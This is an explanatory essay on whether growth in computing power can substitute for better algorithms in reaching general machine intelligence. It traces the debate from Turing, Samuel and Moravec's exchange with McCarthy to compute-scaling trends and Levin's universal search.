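# Whether more computing power can make up for weak algorithms in reaching machine intelligence

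## What the question asks

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about why machines fall short of human intelligence. Some blame a lack of computing power and expect known methods, or quite simple ones, to reach human ability once they run on large enough machines. Others blame a lack of ideas and expect the same methods on a larger machine to improve somewhat and then stall. Much of the dispute concerns weak algorithms, methods that can solve a problem but use far more computation or experience than a better method would. If computing power keeps growing, a weak algorithm might in time do what a good one could do today, without anyone having to discover the good one.

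The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Sutton (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that built in researchers' own knowledge of a subject, because computation kept getting cheaper. He singled out learning and search (trying out many possible courses of action) as methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. His claim covers only methods that improve in this way, and some weak algorithms may not, or may improve too slowly to matter.

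### Three versions of the question

People who argue about whether computing power is enough are often answering different questions:

- Would a weak algorithm reach general intelligence on an unlimited computer? General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out most of the intellectual tasks that people can. This is a question for mathematics, and a yes implies nothing about any machine that exists.
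- Would it do so with computing power that people could actually build? The answer depends on how much the algorithm needs, and on the supply of chips, energy and money.
- By what date? Here the speed of growth matters too, and how long the growth can last.

The online essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates the confusion with an imaginary world whose computer industry has only one way to sort a list, insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. A sceptic in this world declares that the method will never sort a million items, learns that it already has, and moves the limit to a billion. He is wrong each time, because insertion sort works on a list of any length. But the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the length, while the number needed by a better method, quicksort,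 typically grows only a little faster than the length. To sort a billion items, insertion sort needs roughly 10<sup>18</sup> steps, some thirty million times the 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> that quicksort needs.

The essay is mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. It argues that no particular task is impossible for such a model given unlimited resources, but that inefficiency could still put general intelligence out of practical reach. Several readers replied that models don't need to meet so high a standard. One pointed out that people seldom solve completely new problems either, so a machine of limited generality might still outdo them at most tasks. Another thought that language models need only become good enough to help improve themselves. A more doubtful reader asked where further resources would come from once training took up a significant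 part of the world economy. These readers were all discussing what people could build and when, and did not dispute the claim about unlimited resources.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" more broadly, to include hardware, software and data centres. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single machine doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years for that, so developers spread the work over many chips.

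Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and about four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, in total.

Some algorithms need less compute than others to reach the same performance, which makes the models that use them more efficient. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperforms the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated it by extending a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute.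 It found that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty is wide, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times a year.

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) is an early example. It pairs a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest experiments with a 25-fold gain in efficiency, for a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. It includes the caveat that the 25-fold figure might not be typical of AI as a whole.

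Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it treats the gap between a weak algorithm and a good one as a fixed multiplier, and the gap may not be fixed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that relies on effective compute, lists several of the measure's omissions. Some calculations have to run one after another, so extra chips don't speed them up. Algorithmic progress may be larger at one scale than at another, and it may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it adds new ones.

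### Learning by trial and error

Many of the weak algorithms in this dispute learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

Suppose a program has to open a door by entering a three-digit code, 471, on a keypad of ten digits. The situation is the digits pressed so far, and the action is the next digit. The score is 1 if the door opens after the third digit and 0 if it doesn't. After a score of 1, the update raises the probability of each digit the program pressed, in the situation in which it pressed it. After a 0, it changes nothing. At the start every digit has a probability of one in ten, so an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the first success raises the probability of each correct digit to 30%, the next attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3,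 or 27 in 1,000, and learning is quick from there.

The slow part is finding a success at all. The program needs 1,000 attempts on average before its first one, and learns nothing in the meantime. With a six-digit code it needs a million. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, met the same difficulty when they trained a small language model on simulated household chores and on a simulated shopping site. A widely used training method, GRPO, gives the model several attempts at a task, eight in this case, and rates each attempt by comparing it with the others:

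rating = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

When all eight fail, every score equals the average and the ratings contain no information about the task. This happened with 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks in the first round of training. For a similar reason, producers of training tasks discard those that a model never or always solves, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoDataBench*.

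After a success, the program has to work out which actions led to it. If the door opens as soon as 4, 7 and 1 are entered in succession, whatever digits came before, then an attempt that runs 9, 2, 4, 7, 1 succeeds, and the update rule rewards the useless 9 and 2 as much as the rest. The program can separate them only by comparing many attempts. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Fan and colleagues quote AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1961 statement of it. Their household episodes ran up to fifty steps with one result at the end, and GRPO credits every step of an attempt equally.

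### Mapped processes

A program that learns by trial and error also needs a process to practise on. A process is mapped when someone has specified its situations, permitted actions and outcomes well enough for a program to practise on it and receive a score. Board games are already mapped because their rules specify all of this. In noughts and crosses, the situation is the state of the nine squares, the permitted actions are marking any empty square, and three in a row wins. A program can therefore play as many games as its compute allows.

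Handling an invoice takes more work to map. *Instruction-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models for BPMN Model Generation* (2025) describes such a process: file a copy, write a report of the goods received, collect the vendor's invoice, do a three-way match (which compares the invoice with the order and the delivery), report any errors, and schedule the payment. A clerk could work from that description, but a program would also need sample records, a simulated version of the office software, and a test of success. In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a collection of simulated office tasks from the software company Zapier, every task must change some record, and a fixed rule, with no room for judgement, decides whether the result is right by checking only the final state of the records. For the invoice, the rule might check that the right vendor is due the right amount and that no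 other payment went out. *AssetForge* (Liu, Tang and Chen, 2026) sensibly adds that a program that does nothing must not pass.

Unlike the rules of noughts and crosses, a company's written procedure can go out of date, as in a case described in *TRACE* (2026). A program received an invoice for $45,000 and found that the vendor was approved and the order matched. The written procedure required no further review for invoices under $50,000, but company policy had changed and now required the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. Practice on the written procedure would have made the program more reliable at skipping that review, and more compute would have allowed more of that practice.

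### Fixed and exponential inefficiency

How long a weak algorithm has to wait for enough compute depends on how its inefficiency behaves as tasks get harder. The simplest case is a fixed one, where the algorithm needs *k* times as much compute as a better algorithm on every task. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in years is

*t* = log *k* / log *g*

Needing ten times as much compute delays an algorithm by 1.7 years if compute grows fourfold a year, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. The fourfold rate is the low end of Epoch AI's range for growth in training compute, which is four to six times a year. Doubling every two years is Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips. The first rate is faster largely because spending on training is growing. On Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar rises by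 49%. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at that pace, the delay would be 5.8 years.

More compute helps far less when an inefficiency is exponential, as in blind search, which tries sequences of actions without guidance until one succeeds. With ten options at each step, there are 10<sup>*n*</sup> sequences of *n* steps, so each further step multiplies the work by ten. A million times more compute lets the search look only six steps further. The table compares this with the waiting times and with insertion sort, an intermediate case whose disadvantage grows with the length of the list, but far less steeply.

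| Growth in compute | Years, at fourfold a year | Years, at a doubling every two years | Length of list insertion sort can handle | Reach of blind search, ten options a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 times longer | 1 step further |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 19.9 | 32 times longer | 3 steps further |
| 1 million times | 10.0 | 39.9 | 1,000 times longer | 6 steps further |
| 1 trillion times | 19.9 | 79.7 | 1 million times longer | 12 steps further |

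Blind search would succeed on an unlimited computer, but the 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020 would have extended its reach by only four steps. Even if testing a sequence took a single FLOP, far less than it realistically would, the compute that trained Grok 4 would cover every sequence of only 26 steps. Covering fifty steps, the length of the longest household episodes, would take another 39 years of fourfold annual growth, and covering a hundred would take about 122 years.

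Most practical methods do better than blind search. A program that has learned to rule out eight of the ten options at each step can search about twenty steps further with a million times more computing power. A more informative score helps even more. If the keypad lock clicked at every right digit and wrong digits had no effect, the program could find the digits one by one, with at most ten presses for each. A six-digit code would then take at most 60 presses, compared with up to six million for blind search, and the work would grow in proportion to the length of the code instead of exponentially.

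Measurements on small tasks may not show whether a method's inefficiency is constant or grows with the size of the task. On a three-digit code, blind search needs up to 100 times as many presses as the program with the clicking lock, which looks like a delay of about three years at fourfold annual growth. On a twelve-digit code the ratio is 100 billion. Real AI systems also show signs of scale dependence, though much milder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested improvements to language models and found that most gave small gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together these came to less than tenfold, or roughly 10% of all the improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Where gains did depend on scale, the measured rate of progress varied strongly with the older algorithm chosen for comparison. A figure for how inefficient an algorithm is today is therefore of limited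 use without knowing how it changes on larger tasks. A method that needs a thousand times too much compute on every task stays five years behind at fourfold annual growth, while one that needs only a hundred times too much on short tasks may never manage the long ones.

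## Ideas or computing power, 1950 to 1998

### Programming as the main obstacle

The earliest writers on machine intelligence expected the hardware to be the easy part. The British mathematician Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He also estimated how much storage a machine would need to play it well. Estimates for the brain ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of this capacity held visual memories. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits, at least against a blind man, which is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A store of 10<sup>7</sup> digits was already feasible. He thought speed probably needed no improvement, because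 some machine components worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin for inefficiency.

The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. (That comes to about 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits.) He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

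Part of this education could be learning by trial and error, from rewards and punishments. Turing had taught a simple "child machine" a few things this way, though he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also pointed out that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one binary digit, so a teacher giving one signal a second would need about 32 years to convey 10<sup>9</sup> digits. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in some language too, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. A faster computer helps overcome this limit only where a program can generate its own rewards instead of relying on a person, as it can in a game with fixed rules.

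In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to study artificial intelligence. They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was programming: "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They also called blind search inefficient and wanted a theory of the efficiency of calculations to justify excluding it.

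### Two early learning programs

Within a few years, two programs had tested learning from experience on the same model of computer, the IBM 704. The more successful one played checkers (draughts). Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time it had learned to play better than the person who wrote it. The IBM 704 could do up to 12,000 additions a second, or about 430 million in ten hours.

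Samuel estimated that checking every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries on a machine that examined three every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as each side's pieces and freedom of movement. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each player would choose their own best move.

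Samuel tried two ways of learning. The first was to store positions with their scores. A stored score already reflected three moves of looking ahead, so when the position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played good openings and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" but not an expert. He estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least twenty times as many positions (more than a million) and an inordinate amount of machine time to collect them.

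The second method was to adjust the scoring. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead, and changed the weights of its features to reduce such differences. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring. If Alpha lost about three games, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's weights, in case Alpha had settled on a scoring system that no small change would improve. Samuel reported that good amateurs described the resulting player as "tricky but beatable".

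This was far less work than checking every path, but much of the saving came from Samuel's own knowledge. He supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and he found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters. Ten years later it played two games against a newer program from Duke University, whose programmers had put in as much human knowledge of the game as they could. The Duke program seemed to be ahead in both when time ran out. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977), Samuel wrote that it was too early to say which approach was better, and that neither program had beaten the very best human players.

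Samuel wrote in his 1959 paper that computers were already fast enough for programs designed to learn one particular thing, like his own, but that researchers lacked the basic principles. He imagined a general-purpose learner as a randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment. He expected a long wait for practical devices of this kind, because the networks that people could then build or simulate were so much smaller than those of animals.

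The other program started with almost no knowledge. Its inventor, R. M. Friedberg, told The Harvard Crimson in January 1958 that people would have to either reduce activities such as translation to an exact science or build machines "that can do things without being told precisely how". On the IBM 704 he simulated an imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". The procedure tried many programs on Herman. For each position in the program, it recorded how often each possible instruction had been present when the result was right, and chose the most frequent one. Friedberg claimed only limited success. Even on one of the simplest tasks he could think of, the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial.

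As with the keypad lock, the difficulty was that a program learns nothing until it happens on a complete solution. If one task takes 300,000 attempts, getting it and a second, equally hard task right in the same attempt takes about 90 billion. In the second part of the work, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared the machine with versions that didn't grade individual instructions. They found that grading could help and that dividing problems into parts was useful. Samuel's program had a similar advantage from the start, because it could check its scoring after every move instead of waiting for the end of the game.

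### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The exponential growth that makes blind search impractical is called the combinatorial explosion. It was central to an official criticism of AI in 1973, when Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field that it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. Lighthill found the results disappointing and gave the explosion as a general cause. Researchers had written programs that solved small problems and had expected the same methods to work on large ones. But a program that reasons from a store of knowledge has to consider ways of combining the items in it, and the number of combinations grows explosively with the size of the store.

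A store of 20 facts contains about a million possible groups of facts, and a store of 40 contains about a trillion. A program that had to examine every group would therefore need a computer a million times faster to handle twice as many facts in the same time. Lighthill thought the successful programs relied on detailed human knowledge of a particular kind of problem, which they used to decide which groups to ignore. That knowledge was of no use on other problems, so he didn't see these successes as steps towards a general intelligence. British support for AI research fell sharply after his report.

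This argument is sound against blind search, and faster machines do not overcome it. It is weaker as a prediction about all general methods, because it assumes that only knowledge supplied by people can reduce the number of combinations. Samuel's program had learned some of that knowledge itself, though only the weights. People and animals also cope with large numbers of possibilities, so some method of doing so must exist.

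### Moravec's case for raw power

Three years later Moravec (1976), a researcher at Stanford's AI laboratory, blamed the same poor results on the computers. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that the machines used in AI were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, that this shortage was distorting research, and that the electronics industry could eliminate it in about ten years. He had reached this view while working on computer vision, for which the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow.

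He began with examples from animals to show that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and good eyes independently of vertebrates, and a film by the underwater explorer Jacques Cousteau showed an octopus working out how to pull the cork from a bowl with a lobster inside. Crows, whose brains are organized differently from those of mammals, can recognize quantities of up to seven without counting, while people can recognize up to three or four.

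Moravec also had an answer to the combinatorial explosion, although he didn't mention Lighthill. The search for the best arrangement of many components grows exponentially with their number. A designer can avoid most of that search by building small parts first and combining them into larger ones. If a device has 12 components with ten options for each, a search of all the arrangements covers a trillion cases. Designing four groups of three components separately covers only 4,000, plus some work to fit the groups together. Moravec admitted that the result would probably be wasteful, and he thought the same was true of evolution, which built up from molecules to cells, organs and animals. The method depends on being able to tell whether a part is good before the whole exists, which Friedberg's learner mostly could not do.

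#### Estimating the power of the brain

His first estimate compared human vision with a vision program. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a picture of a million points. Near the eye, thin layers of neurons apply simple operations, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers, so he assumed it applies a thousand operations to each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million points.

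On the PDP-10, a carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, and would have taken 160 seconds for a million points. The shortfall was therefore

10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

Moravec then reduced his estimate by a factor of ten, because a computer needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

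The second estimate covered the whole brain and didn't depend on knowing what any part of it does. Moravec measured computing power by the number of different states a device can move to next. If there are *N* equally likely next states and a move takes *t* seconds, the power in bits per second is

power = log<sub>2</sub> *N* / *t*

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. That allows 2<sup>40 billion</sup> possible next states each millisecond, or 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits per second. A PDP-10 instruction combined one of 2<sup>5</sup> commands with one of 2<sup>4</sup> registers and one of 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations, so the machine made a 27-bit choice every microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, however, and correcting for this reduced the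 figure to 8.5 million, or roughly 10<sup>7</sup>. By these estimates, the brain is about four million times more powerful, which Moravec rounded to "about a million times".

The two estimates agree well, but the second is a weak check on the first. It measures how many states a device could reach, not whether reaching them does useful work. It also depends heavily on what counts as the device. Moravec noted that if someone could rewire the computer's 100,000 switching components for each new task, its power would rise to 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second. The brain would then be only 40 times as powerful. But a researcher who shared the machine with other users and ran programs through an interpreter, a convenient but slow arrangement, might get as little as 10,000 bits per second.

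#### The price of human equivalence

Moravec next plotted the falling price of electronics. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, and by 1976 a five-dollar calculator contained transistors at about a twentieth of a cent each. He described the trend as a tenfold fall every five years. Mass markets had sometimes produced a hundredfold fall in that time, and he thought cheap processors were about to create another such market. He therefore predicted a hundredfold fall over the next five years and a tenfold fall over the five after that, or a thousandfold fall in a decade.

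In 1976, $1,000 would buy a small computer and memory, together somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would buy a thousand of these machines. After a thousandfold fall in prices, it would buy the equivalent of a million, "putting human equivalence within reach" by about 1986. If prices followed the established trend, that fall would take 15 years, until 1991. Moravec devoted much of the rest of the essay to a network for connecting the processors and to ways of programming them together, though he described the software as only partly worked out.

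#### The comparison with flight

The best-known part of the essay compares AI research with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. An aircraft is very hard to design without enough power for its weight, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers then learn aerodynamics much faster from bad aeroplanes than they could from first principles. Moravec thought AI researchers were like aircraft designers without an engine. They were looking for efficient methods, sometimes without knowing whether any existed, when brute-force methods were already available and needed only a faster machine. He expected clumsy programs on powerful computers to come first and to help produce better ones.

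The history of flight only partly supports Moravec's comparison. In 1903 the American inventor Samuel Langley tried twice to launch a full-size aircraft with an engine about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and it fell into the Potomac both times. The Wrights, who had worked for years on wing shapes and control, flew nine days after his second attempt. Power was necessary but not sufficient. The comparison also assumes a crude design that works once it has enough power, as a shingle leaves the ground with an engine behind it. AI would have needed a crude program that would clearly show general intelligence if it ran fast enough, and Moravec's most important reader denied that it had one.

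### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal and was Moravec's adviser, responded to the essay with about a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). The computer file is dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay. McCarthy doubted the essay's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

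These two opinions are compatible, because both follow from the belief that the program matters most. A billionfold increase in computing power might be wasted on the wrong program, while the right one might need no increase at all. The second opinion was bolder, and McCarthy offered no calculation to support it. He was estimating that a program nobody had written would need less computing power than a single PDP-10 could supply.

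He then conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed. So he allowed that extra power might save time even if it wasn't strictly necessary. The two men nearly agreed on whether AI laboratories should want bigger computers, but they disagreed about whether the increase would be enough with existing ideas.

He also said that engineers had no reason to use networks of neurons just because animals do, since evolution can't reach every possible design, though he added that he might have misunderstood the point. He called Moravec's speculation about intelligent conflict between sperm whales and squid "far out", and thought modern humans probably were the most intelligent animals as individuals, which Moravec had doubted. He remarked too that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple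 life. If anything, this supports Moravec's argument, because it leaves less time for the steps from simple animals to people.

The most damaging comments concerned brute force. McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism, but said its claim that most AI problems have known brute-force solutions was "simply false". He backed this up with Moravec's own figures. If the visual system applies a thousand operations to each picture and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds per operation, the machine can completely process one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

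This objection is strong because it separates speed from ability. A machine that is a million times too slow can't steer a robot, but given time it can still show that a method works. Nobody had shown that a method for vision worked, even slowly. Elsewhere in the essay, Moravec gave a good reply, arguing that greater power would let researchers compare competing methods by experiment. Someone who waits two days for each picture will test very few ideas in a year. But by arguing that computing power would help researchers find the right methods, Moravec implicitly accepted that nobody had found them yet.

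Moravec kept the disputed sentence in *Intelligent Machines* (1977), where he thanks McCarthy and others for their help. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described McCarthy's view as the orthodoxy of the time. According to Moravec, McCarthy used to say that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins, and that existing computers would then be enough.

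### Later estimates, 1978 to 1998

Over the next two decades, Moravec raised his estimate of the power required a hundredfold and moved the date when he expected the necessary hardware from the 1980s to the 2020s. In the table, a PDP-10 counts as 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second.

| Date of estimate | Instructions per second for human equivalence | Price of the machine | When it would be available |
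|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10<sup>12</sup> (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1978 | 10<sup>12</sup> | $10 million | By the 21st century |
| Mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A cheap machine | The 2020s |

By the end of the 1970s Moravec had given up hope of a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, which explains the first delay. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he calculated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers would match a brain, at a cost of $100 billion, and that a ten-thousandfold fall in prices over twenty years would reduce this to $10 million. He now also said that a powerful enough computer would still need the right program, and that people disagreed about how long it would take to write. He based his own guess on evolution, which had taken roughly 300 million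 years for each step from neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to people. Electronics had taken 30 years for each step, from switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so "truly smart machines" should arrive by 2010. Three evenly spaced dates are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly since the machines of 1980 were semi-intelligent only by a generous standard.

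The 1998 estimate again started from the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina performs a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

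The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the step from the retina to the brain. In the mid-1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but he changed to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The chapter gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only a thousand. Scaling by neurons would therefore make his estimate of the computing power needed 100 times smaller. Even an error this large would move the predicted dates by less than seven years if computing power for a given price kept doubling every year, as Moravec found it was doing by the late 1990s.

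Moravec also had an explanation for the slow progress that had troubled Lighthill. Computers had become much cheaper, but AI researchers had bought cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones. Their machines cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. The power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. It then rose to over 100 MIPS by 1997, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across the country. Chess was the exception to the long standstill in computing power, because special machines had brought chess programs to the level of the world champion.

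The timing fits Moravec's view, but thirty years of work on methods also produced results in that decade, and he doesn't separate the two causes in his history. Some progress had also come without extra computing power. Over about ten years, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built specialized mathematical knowledge into a program called MACSYMA, which could solve algebra and calculus problems that people would otherwise not have attempted. This was the kind of success Lighthill described, useful only in its own subject.

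### Hardware, intelligence and what the estimates omit

Moravec's long-range hardware forecasts were good, but his ten-year forecast was far too early. A million dollars did not buy 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second in 1986. By Moravec's figures, it did by 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. His 1978 forecast was roughly right, since supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars did a few times 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second in 1998. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can do about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> simple arithmetic operations a second, close to the 10<sup>14</sup>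 he thought necessary. He was further off on memory, since he expected a brain-sized program to need 100 million megabytes and the card has about 24,000.

Machines capable of 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, which would have counted as human equivalents in 1976, existed in the late 1990s but did nothing resembling human thought. Moravec replied that their owners needed them for scientific calculations and that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so researchers had never tested whether it could be done. That reply is fair for 1998, but it doesn't explain why the same power, once it was cheap, still needed new methods before programs could do a wide range of intellectual work. Moravec himself came to expect intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, a later magazine article, he expected robots with computers of 10<sup>14</sup>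 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after he expected such computers to be cheap.

One reason for the gap is that Moravec's estimate assumes a good program. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec pointed out that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole. Writing such a program requires knowing what the group does. Researchers knew this for the retina, which is why he started there, but not for most of the brain. The estimate therefore gives the power needed by a program that already uses the ideas McCarthy thought were missing, and it puts no limit on how much more a weak algorithm might need.

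It also leaves out learning. Moravec noted that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so people must acquire most of what they know after birth. He suggested that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. He did not estimate the total computation this learning would take, a quantity that later forecasters made central to their estimates.

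## Proofs about unlimited computing power, 1973 to 2011

McCarthy doubted in 1976 that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. Three years earlier, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin had published a method that solves a wide class of problems as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, but it wouldn't matter on an unlimited computer. Other researchers proved comparable results about learning and acting. Together these results are the strongest argument that a crude method is enough in principle, and they also show how much computing power it would need.

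### Levin's universal search

Levin's method applies to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are right. The method tries every possible program and checks whatever each one prints, so it requires no knowledge of factoring.

It can't run the programs one after another, because some never stop and the search would get stuck on the first of these. It has to share its time among them. The computer scientist Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

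1. In phase *i*, the search takes every program shorter than *i* bits.
2. It runs each program of *l* bits for 2<sup>*i*−*l*</sup> steps, so each added bit of length halves a program's time.
3. It checks every output and stops if one is correct.
4. Otherwise it begins the next phase, in which every program gets twice as long.

In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. A 20-bit program that needs a million steps will finish in phase 40, when it gets 2<sup>20</sup> steps, or 1,048,576. If no program in the language is the beginning of another, phase 40 takes at most 2<sup>40</sup> steps, about a trillion, and the earlier phases together take at most that many more.

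For any program of *l* bits that solves the problem, the bound on Levin's search is

search time ≤ 2<sup>*l*</sup> × (program's running time + time to check its output)

This holds for the best program too, even if nobody knows which one it is. The multiplier depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem, so the search is slower than the best factoring program by the same factor however large the number to be factored.

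Levin's colleagues were not especially excited. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin recalls that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and preferred another result in the same paper. Levin published both results in a hurry because he was in trouble with the communist authorities and might soon have lost the chance.

### The cost of each bit

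The table shows how much computing it takes to find programs of three lengths that each run for a million steps. The delays are for someone who uses Levin's search, relative to someone who already has the program.

| Length of program | Multiplier | Steps to find it | Delay at fourfold annual growth | Delay at a doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10 years | 40 years |
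| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 50 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>301</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>307</sup> | 500 years | 2,000 years |

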